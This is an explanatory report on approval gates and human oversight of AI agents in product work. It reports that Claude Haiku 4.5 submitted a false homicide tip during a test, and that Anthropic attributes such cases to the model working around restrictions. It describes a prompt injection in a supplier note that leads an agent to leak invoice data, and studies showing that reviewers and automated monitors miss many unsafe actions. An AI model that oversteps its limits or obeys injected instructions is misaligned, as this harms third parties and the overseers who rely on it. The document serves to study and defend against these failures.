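The clearest example is an automated test from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for tips to the police. The model submitted a tip about someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

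Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Written rules often have gaps like this because they cover only the harms their writers thought of. Software that blocked every submission except those to approved test pages would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

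The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little direct harm. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

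The invoicing firm could easily have a similar accident. An agent that tests the sign-up form every night might submit it each time, adding customers who don't exist to the firm's records. If it did this 20 times a night during the four-week A/B test, it would add 560 false sign-ups to the 2,560 real ones. A second agent could then mistake the inflated completion rate for a success, unless the code that assigns versions excluded the false sign-ups.

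### Which lessons carry over

An agent in a product loop differs from a chatbot mainly in how far its errors can spread. A chatbot misinforms one customer at a time, even if it repeats the same error. If the invoicing firm's support chatbot handles 300 conversations a month and gets 1% of them wrong, three customers get bad advice. An interviewing agent that suggests paying by PayPal to customers can get PayPal onto the roadmap, and engineers may spend weeks on a feature that hardly anyone wanted. An experimenting agent that builds a faulty form exposes everyone assigned to that version to the fault, which was 2,000 people in the sign-up test. If the primary metric is also wrong, the fault reaches every new customer after launch.

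Errors inside the product management loop are also harder to notice than a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a web page that contradicted it and several hundred dollars at stake. A customer whose remark an agent misreads never sees the resulting finding, and nobody complains that the firm didn't build something it never proposed, so the firm has to look for these errors itself.

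Small error rates also add up over a series of steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time, it gets all ten right only 74% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Later steps can catch earlier mistakes, as when an A/B test shows that a change based on a misread interview has no effect. But this works only if the later step uses different evidence, which was not the case at OpenAI, where the training and the test both relied on users' approval.

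The old cases are weak evidence about how often today's agents fail. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably a much simpler program. The models behind the MyCity and Cursor chatbots were also far less capable than current ones. All these cases became famous because something went wrong, and there is no count of the conversations that went well. The Nubank figures have the opposite bias, since a company chose to publish them.

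In another respect, the comparison makes product agents look safer than they are. The chatbots were wrong about fares, laws and login rules, which people could look up. A roadmap has no correct order to look up, so a firm can't catch a bad proposal that way. It has to set its own standards before the agent starts, including what the agent may promise customers.

Better models don't fix a badly chosen goal. A stronger model would probably have known the rule on bereavement fares, but one rewarded for thumbs-up ratings might have flattered people in subtler ways, and the testers might not have noticed.

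## How approval gates work and why they fail

A firm can enforce its standards with approval gates. A gate works only if the software blocks the agent until a person decides, and only if that person pays attention. Engineers know how to build the software, but the evidence on whether reviewers pay attention is discouraging.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose the invoicing firm's agent has built the new sign-up form and wants to test it on customers. A gate at that point could work like this:

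| Part | At the invoicing firm |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any command that would show a new version to customers |
| What the agent submits | The exact version of the form, the test plan, the evidence for the change and what could go wrong |
| What the reviewer sees | The firm's rules, both forms side by side, and figures taken straight from the logs |
| Possible answers | Approve, approve for fewer customers, send back with a comment, reject this version, reject the idea |
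| If nobody answers | The request expires after two working days and the old form stays |
| Record | Who decided, when, why, and what was on the screen |
| Reversal | A switch that restores the old form, which someone has tried out before launch |

The release software should enforce the approval trigger. If the trigger exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent has to judge whether its own action needs approval. Claude Haiku 4.5 was able to send a false police tip partly because its instructions didn't mention submitting forms.

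The reviewer needs more options than yes and no. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If a product manager rejects a form because it hides the price, they need a way to tell the agent whether to show the price or drop the idea. Otherwise the agent may propose nearly the same form again.

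If nobody answers an approval request, the agent should treat that as a refusal. If unanswered requests were approved automatically after two days, the gate would only give people notice of a change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting of its coding agent in which an automated check, not the user, reviews risky actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program shuts down. An agent should still be able to switch off a harmful change at any time without permission.

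An approval should also cover only the version of the action the reviewer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking again if any detail changes after the review.

### What the reviewer sees

Most approval requests show only the agent's next action, which can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

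Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
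| The user's rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Spelling out the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, so the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

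Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad, while a reviewer at work might see one bad request in a hundred. But the volunteers were judging invented tasks and had nothing to lose, so real reviewers might be more careful.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

Approval is only one way for people to oversee an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes approving each decision from monitoring the system and stepping in when something unusual happens, and from setting goals and reviewing overall performance. In the sign-up case, the product manager could approve the form before launch, watch for errors while the test runs, or review all the agent's tests at the end of the quarter.

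Only approval can stop a harmful change before it reaches any customers. Monitoring limits the damage if someone notices the problem and can stop the test quickly. An audit comes too late for the customers already affected, but it can reveal patterns that no single decision shows, such as an agent that overestimates the benefit of nearly all its proposals.

People who work with coding agents already combine these methods. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes.

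### When a review is worth its cost

A firm can't have a person approve everything, so it needs a rule for placing gates. A review is worthwhile when

chance of harm × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose a change has a 2% chance of costing the firm $50,000, and a reviewer would catch the problem 60% of the time. The review is worth 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $600. If it takes 15 minutes of a $100-an-hour employee's time and the delay costs another $100, the review costs $125, so the firm should review the change. If another change has a 0.5% chance of costing $2,000, a review with the same catch rate is worth only $6, which is less than the $25 cost of the reviewer's time.

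The loss in this formula is what remains after the firm has reversed the change. Suppose the first change is a faulty page that loses $2,000 a day and would go unnoticed for 25 days. If automatic monitoring restored the old page after one day, the loss would fall to $2,000 and the value of a review from $600 to $24. The firm might then benefit more from spending on monitoring than on reviewers.

The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good changes. If reviewers reject 5% of good changes, and each would have earned $1,000, these rejections add nearly $50 to the average cost of a review. The rule also uses averages, so a firm that could not survive a $50,000 loss should review changes with a much smaller chance of causing one.

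The first estimate of the chance of harm will be a guess. The gate's records can improve it by showing how many earlier changes of the same kind went wrong.

### Too many proposals to review

Kuaishou's AgentX produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would have taken one person 93.5 hours, or more than six hours a day for 15 working days. Reviewing only the 106 ideas that passed AgentX's automatic checks and human review would still have taken about an hour and 45 minutes a day.

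Shortlisting saves time by having software reject most ideas before a person sees them. It can let through a bad idea that the software rates highly, and it also rejects good ideas that the reviewer never finds out about.

A person who reviews an AI's rejections may not rescue many of the good proposals among them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a global health competition, some of them with recommendations from GPT-4. People were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had the model's help. On subjective criteria, they followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. According to a later iStart article about the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the explanations made people especially likely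 to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones.

An easy precaution is to have someone review ten randomly chosen rejected ideas without seeing the software's reasons for rejecting them. At 15 minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. If three of the ten deserved a test, the software's shortlisting is probably too strict.

Batching means approving a group of similar changes together. If each of 20 changes has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 10%. A reviewer who reads three of the 20 has a 15% chance of reading a particular bad one. However, reviewing changes together can reveal how they interact, which separate reviews can miss, as OpenAI found with its flattering update.

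Spending limits let an agent act without asking as long as each action stays below a set amount of money or number of customers. Small losses can still add up. With a limit of $100 per discount, an agent could give 30 customers $50 each and spend $1,500 in a day. There should therefore be a limit on the daily total as well, and the software should count related actions together so that an agent can't avoid the limits by splitting a large action into small ones.

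Standing rules also miss things their writers didn't foresee. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In the first sample, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what they had authorised) than those the system asked each time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with an interval from about 10 to 40 points. Asking each time wasn't strong protection either, since people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

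### Why reviewers approve too readily

Researchers call the underlying problem automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to the same article. People evidently do refuse when asked about the direction of the work, though plans may also be wrong more often than commands.

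To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check caught all but six of the commands that testers refused, so adding human review would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

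The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop. Another possible explanation is that people who click without reading are more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

These testers were not working on their own code and had little reason to protect it, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it wants customers to let its agents run longer without interruption. Still, a catch rate this low would change where a firm should put its gates. In the $50,000 example, a review that catches 13.6% of problems is worth $136, barely more than the $125 it costs. At a 5% catch rate, the review is worth only $50, so the firm loses money on it.

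Developers' own accounts also suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, actions went through without a prompt because users had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

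Attentive reviewers can still miss the most important kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as two swapped digits, and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. By analogy, a product manager would probably notice a sign-up rate of 680%, but might approve a test whose primary metric counts the wrong thing.

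Beck and colleagues also required some people to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those people rejected fewer wrong figures, but overall accuracy didn't fall because they also rejected fewer correct ones. A gate that takes one click to approve and a written explanation to refuse has a similar bias towards approval. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove it.

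Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work similar to their real jobs. A product manager deciding on a few changes to her own product is closer to those experts than to Anthropic's testers. She would probably lose much of that advantage if the agent sent her 50 requests a day.

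### Amazon's sign-off rules

Amazon tightened its reviews after failures that AI tools may have contributed to, but it denies having the best-known rule that news outlets attributed to it.

In December 2025, an error disrupted a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. After the Financial Times blamed AI, Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured access role and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same error. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a colleague to review access to live systems.

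Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026, including one that locked customers out of checkout for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, so the rule remains unconfirmed.

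News reports also describe a broader measure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained documents in which a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned "controlled friction" for releases to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the temporary policy covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Such a policy would apply to a change whether or not an engineer had used AI to make it, so these reports could be true even if Amazon has no special rule for AI.

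Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The mistake reached the website even though a person had to act on the AI's advice first. A second engineer would have helped only by knowing the system better or checking where the advice came from. Amazon has not published figures showing whether its extra reviews reduced outages.

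### Improving the reviews

Reviewers need figures that come from code the agent can't edit, as in Meta's system. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle to the history of an agent's actions. Their software records which files the agent used to make each new file and ignores the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 rule violations. When the software also blocked what it detected, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

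Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from its automated check, so the agent can't use them to win approval. When its engineers included the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the check did worse on their test set. In an early test, the check still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

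When criteria are fixed before the test, the reviewer can compare the agent's report with them. The reviewer can also make a provisional decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice when they have to decide first. The product manager could rank the card field, the export feature and the database herself, then open the agent's ranking and look into the differences. This takes too long for small changes but is reasonable for a quarterly roadmap.

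A written case against each proposal might also help, though the evidence is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The case against should therefore make claims the reviewer can check in a minute or two. "Two of the twelve people interviewed were only comparing prices", with links to both transcripts, is more useful than a warning that the sample may be biased. The objections should also be specific to each proposal, because a reviewer would soon skip ones that were always the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025), however, concludes from two studies that it is difficult to give meaningful help to people judging an AI that is usually but not always right.

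Planted errors show whether a reviewer is paying attention. A firm can copy Anthropic's method by occasionally adding a bad proposal that the software will never carry out, and telling the reviewer afterwards. The results also provide the catch rate used in the placement rule. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. The firm should plant conceptual errors, such as a badly chosen metric, as well as wrong digits. It should also count how many good proposals the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

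Paying people to be accurate may not help. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no improvement, although the bonus was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, so a firm could ask sceptical employees to do some of the reviewing.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse and the time to use it. If the sales director has already announced the launch date, the product manager's approval is a formality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which is a reason to name the person responsible for each decision. However, naming a reviewer who can't refuse only gives the firm someone to blame.

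### The cost in speed

The main objection to gates is that they cancel out the time agents save. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though the teams that turned it on may already have been more productive.

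The same approval delay slows a short product loop proportionally more than a long one. The sign-up test takes six weeks in all, so waiting a day for approval lengthens it by about 2%. At Kuaishou, where some tests last one or two days, the same wait would lengthen those tests by 50% to 100%.

Supporters of gates can also reply that reversible changes don't need individual approval if they stay within limits. Claude Code's automatic mode works this way. The agent can edit files inside its project without a check because the developer can restore the old versions, but commands with wider effects go through an automated check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses this mode for all his coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

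The invoicing firm could let its agent reword buttons for up to 5% of visitors, one test at a time, with software that restores the old wording if sign-ups fall sharply. That is about 50 people a week, too few for the software to detect a drop in completion from 60% to 55%, so the firm would have to accept some small losses in return for the speed. The limits should also cover actions that only look reversible, such as sending an email, which the agent can't take back once 4,000 customers have read it.

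## Decisions that need a human sign-off

The rule for placing gates is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, but this covers only the firm's own money and works only if the firm's goals and the agent's limits stay the same. Decisions that could harm customers or strangers, or that would change those goals or limits, need a sign-off, which is approval by a named person who has the authority to refuse and answers for the result.

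### Four tests

The first test is whether the firm can undo the decision. It can restore an old sign-up form in a minute, but it can't take back what an agent said in a user interview. Undoing a decision also means reversing its effects on people. Switching off a price test doesn't refund the customers who paid the higher price.

The need for sign-off also depends on who would bear the harm. The invoicing firm is entitled to risk its own revenue by testing a reworded button that might reduce sign-ups, but a price test could overcharge people who haven't agreed to that risk.

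Some decisions also commit the firm legally, such as promising something to a customer or using personal data in a new way. Finally, a decision can change the agent's goal or limits. If an agent switches its goal from the number of people who end up paying to the number who finish the form, it changes every later decision and makes its results look better.

An agent can act alone if the firm can undo the action and would bear any harm itself, and if the action creates no legal commitment and doesn't change the goal or limits. Removing the card field meets every condition except the one about the goal. The firm could put the field back and would bear most of the loss, but the agent would be deciding how much revenue to risk for more trials.

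Applied to the whole loop, the tests give roughly this division:

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | Who signs | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview guide | Draft it, rehearse it, choose follow-ups within it | Product manager, once per guide | A leading question repeats in every interview |
| Contact with children or vulnerable people | Stop the interview and alert a person | A trained researcher, after legal advice | The person interviewed bears the harm, and an apology may not undo it |
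| Cosmetic tests | Write, launch and reverse them within set limits | Product manager signs the limits, not each test | The losses are small, reversible and the firm's own |
| Prices | Forecast demand and draft a test | The executive responsible for revenue, after legal advice | Customers pay the difference |
| Data collection | Use existing data for the purpose customers were told about | Whoever is responsible for privacy | The firm can delete data but can't undo a leak |
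| Promises to customers | Quote an existing policy and link to it | The manager whose team must keep the promise | The customer can hold the firm to it |
| Removal of features | Count the users, find the contracts, draft the notice | Product manager, and the sales director if a contract mentions the feature | Customers may have built their work around it |
| Roadmap | Collect evidence, rank proposals, argue against them | Head of product | It commits months of work and settles what the firm is trying to become |
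| Choice of metrics | Suggest some and check that the logs record them | Product manager, before the test starts | The agent would otherwise choose how the firm grades it |
| The agent's permissions | Ask for access, or give it up | Head of engineering | Wider access makes every other mistake in this table possible |

Some rows are debatable. For example, a firm could reasonably let an agent reorder minor repairs, since a roadmap is easy to change on paper. In a three-person company, one founder may hold every role in the third column. She can still make the decisions separately, for instance by waiting until at least the next day to widen the agent's permissions when a blocked task makes her want to.

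### What the law requires

Most of these sign-offs are prudent rather than legally required. The rules in force in December 2026 mainly govern what a firm must tell people and how it may use their data, and they seldom specify who inside the firm decides.

The clearest new duty comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice has to come at the start of the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A firm that builds its own AI interviewer and uses it under its own name counts as a provider.

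The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but children and other vulnerable people are likely to need reminders, and notices for children must be in language they understand. A firm can't avoid this duty by calling its interviews a test, because the exemption for development work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

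The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws vary. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires disclosure when a consumer clearly asks. New York signed a law this year limiting the chatbot features available to children (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). California's rule might not apply to an interview about an abandoned form, since that may not count as selling. Telling every respondent that the interviewer is an AI is simpler than working out which rule covers each one.

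US federal law allows recording a conversation if one party consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting personal data. If that basis is consent, people must be able to refuse and to withdraw it later. Children often can't consent by themselves. US federal law, for example, requires a parent, not anyone at the firm, to agree before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13.

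The GDPR comes closest to requiring a human decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. EU data protection authorities say the human must have the authority to change the decision, so a reviewer who approves everything doesn't satisfy the rule.

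Few decisions in the product loop reach that threshold. Choosing a form's layout does not, but an agent's decision to close accounts for suspected fraud might well. So might a decision to charge a particular person a price so high that it keeps them from buying.

The AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but lawmakers have postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, as Houthoff's *AI Act* explains. An agent that plans software features would not normally count as high-risk.

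Consumer protection law applies whether a person or an AI wrote the words. EU law and the US Federal Trade Commission Act both prohibit misleading customers. In Canada, Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. EU sellers must also tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

No general law in the EU or the United States requires a person to approve an interview guide, an A/B test, a metric, a roadmap or the removal of a feature, or to set an ordinary price. An unregulated software firm could lawfully hand all of these decisions to an agent if the results complied with the rules on disclosure, data and fair dealing. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses have stricter rules.

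### Instacart's price tests

In 2022 Instacart, the American grocery-delivery company, bought Eversight, whose software uses AI to run price experiments for shops and brands. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%, and that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

Outsiders ran their own experiment to find out what prices shoppers were seeing. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union, describes five tests in September 2025. Volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. Of the 437 people who reported prices, 193 sent in records complete enough to analyse.

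About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

The most quoted figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, is an extrapolation that applies the 7% to the $17,424 Instacart estimates such a family spends. A family would lose that much only if it saw the high prices all year and would otherwise have seen the low ones. If the software kept reassigning people at random, the gains and losses would mostly cancel out. The investigators did not follow any household over time.

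They also tested whether Instacart charged some groups more. Prices showed no statistically significant difference by age, income, gender, race or earlier use of the app. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers at random and used no personal data, although 193 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

Instacart first defended the tests as limited, short-term and confined to ten retail partners. But Target, whose prices varied in the investigation, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

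In mid-December, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent Instacart a formal demand for information, according to RTTNews' *Instacart Shares Slide After Report Of FTC Probe Into AI Pricing Practices* (2025). The agency would not confirm an investigation. Instacart ended its price tests on 22 December, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company said the tests "missed the mark for some customers" and that families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

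Lawmakers were already working on pricing, and they have since passed several laws. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* sets out the main state rules, most of which make exceptions for discounts and loyalty schemes:

| State | Rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used personal data to set a price | 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a person more for untaxed food | 1 October 2026 |
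| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not base customised prices on personal data; other online sellers generally must disclose increases | 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries | 1 August 2027 |

New York's legislature has also passed a broader ban, which business groups were still urging the governor to veto in mid-November, according to Clark's *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026). New York City's council has approved its own ban, Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. In August, the FTC proposed a federal policy under which companies that secretly personalise prices could face charges (PBS, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, 2026). The proposal calls for disclosure but doesn't declare the practice unlawful, according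 to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026).

All these rules concern prices based on personal data. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compares the Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey laws, and the definitions it gives share that condition. Tests like Instacart's would probably remain legal if they really were random. However, keeping a customer on the same price requires a customer ID, which a lawyer might argue is personal data, and no court seems to have settled this. A firm that blocked only the tests the law clearly forbids would probably have run this one.

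A reviewer could have stopped it by asking ordinary questions: what would happen if two customers compared their screens, what the differences added up to over a whole basket, since Instacart described the change to each product as negligible, and whether Target knew. She could also have checked whether any of the prices shown were misleading. At one Washington store, everybody paid $4.99 for the same ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some people seemed to be getting a better deal than others.

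She should also have asked for a less harmful design. Instacart could have varied prices between stores or from week to week, so that everyone shopping in a store at the same time paid the same price. Such a test takes longer, because there are far fewer stores and weeks than customers. Instacart could also have tested only discounts from the normal price, so that nobody paid extra.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

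The University of Zurich's experiment had more human review than Instacart's tests appear to have had, and it caused more outrage. To test whether AI could change people's minds, a research team posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder reports that the team's accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta when an argument has shifted their view.

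Nobody on the Reddit forum knew that researchers were using AI-generated posts to run a persuasion experiment on them. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit issued what it called formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

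A university ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, a spokeswoman told Ho (2025). According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers also read the comments before posting them to check that none was harmful or unethical. Neither check prevented the harm. Reading a comment can reveal offensive wording, but the problem with the comment from a rape survivor was that the survivor didn't exist. The forum's moderators also said that the team switched from the kind of argument the committee had authorised to arguments personalised for each user without going back to the committee, which would mean that the approval was for a different experiment.

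Article 50 might not have stopped the study either, even if it had been in force. The European Commission exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, though research ethics and data protection law still apply. A company studying how to persuade customers could not rely on that exemption once it used the system to sell.

Telling people they were arguing with an AI might have changed how they responded. Research ethics sometimes permits deception for this reason, usually with independent approval and an explanation to participants afterwards. A reviewer should therefore have asked why the researchers couldn't use volunteers who had agreed to some deception, and whether the moderators would give permission. She should also have asked what the team would say to a real survivor who confided in the AI posing as one. If the team had no good answer to that, it could at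 least have dropped the invented life stories and tested the arguments alone.

Product teams can end up in the same position without intending to. An interviewing agent that tells a joiner "I run a small business too" to put them at ease is inventing a human identity, and the firm may get franker answers because of it. The reviewer of an interview guide should explicitly forbid such claims, even if the agent has already disclosed that it is an AI.

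### The case for fewer sign-offs and the case for more

One argument for fewer sign-offs is that reviewers are slow and often approve proposals without reading them. Kuaishou lets experts stop one system's strategies only if those strategies endanger the platform, and the company still reports gains.

If a firm requires approval for experiments but not for ordinary releases, its teams will be tempted to release changes to everyone without testing them, which exposes more customers and teaches the firm less. Instacart's case is somewhat similar. If a shop had raised all its prices by 7%, every customer would have paid more, but there would have been no experiment to expose. Approval rules should therefore depend on how a change affects people, whether or not the firm calls it a test.

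One argument for more sign-offs is that small harms add up. Suppose the invoicing firm's agent runs 30 small tests a year, and each winning change lowers the share of visitors who end up paying by 0.2 percentage points. No single test would detect a loss that small, but 30 such changes could cut the share from 15% to 9%. Signing off on every test wouldn't help much, because each change would pass a review on its own. Somebody has to check the total effect, and keeping a small group of customers on an old version also makes that possible.

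The other argument is that accountability can't be delegated. Product managers at Microsoft said so, and courts and regulators deal with the firm, not its software. This is right, but a person can be accountable without approving every action. A product manager who sets the limits for an agent's tests of cosmetic changes can answer for those tests, as a restaurant owner answers for meals she didn't taste. The argument is much stronger when the harm falls on people outside the firm, because they will want a person who can explain why the firm thought the risk to them was acceptable.

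The two sides disagree less than it seems if the firm approves some kinds of action in advance and others case by case. For cosmetic tests, a person needs to review the limits carefully and sign off on them once, then renew that approval perhaps every quarter. Price tests, new data collection and contact with vulnerable people need sign-off each time.

### When to remove a gate, and when to restore it

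A firm can remove a gate once harm is so rare that reviews cost more than they save. Rearranging the earlier rule gives the harm rate at which the two are equal:

break-even harm rate = cost of review and delay ÷ (loss × chance the reviewer catches it)

In the earlier example, a review cost $125 and the reviewer caught 60% of problems. If a harmful change causes $2,000 in losses before the firm reverses it, review breaks even when about 10% of changes are harmful (125 ÷ (2,000 × 0.6)). If the loss is $50,000, review breaks even at about 0.4%. The loss should include what customers lose, or the firm will first remove the gates that protect other people.

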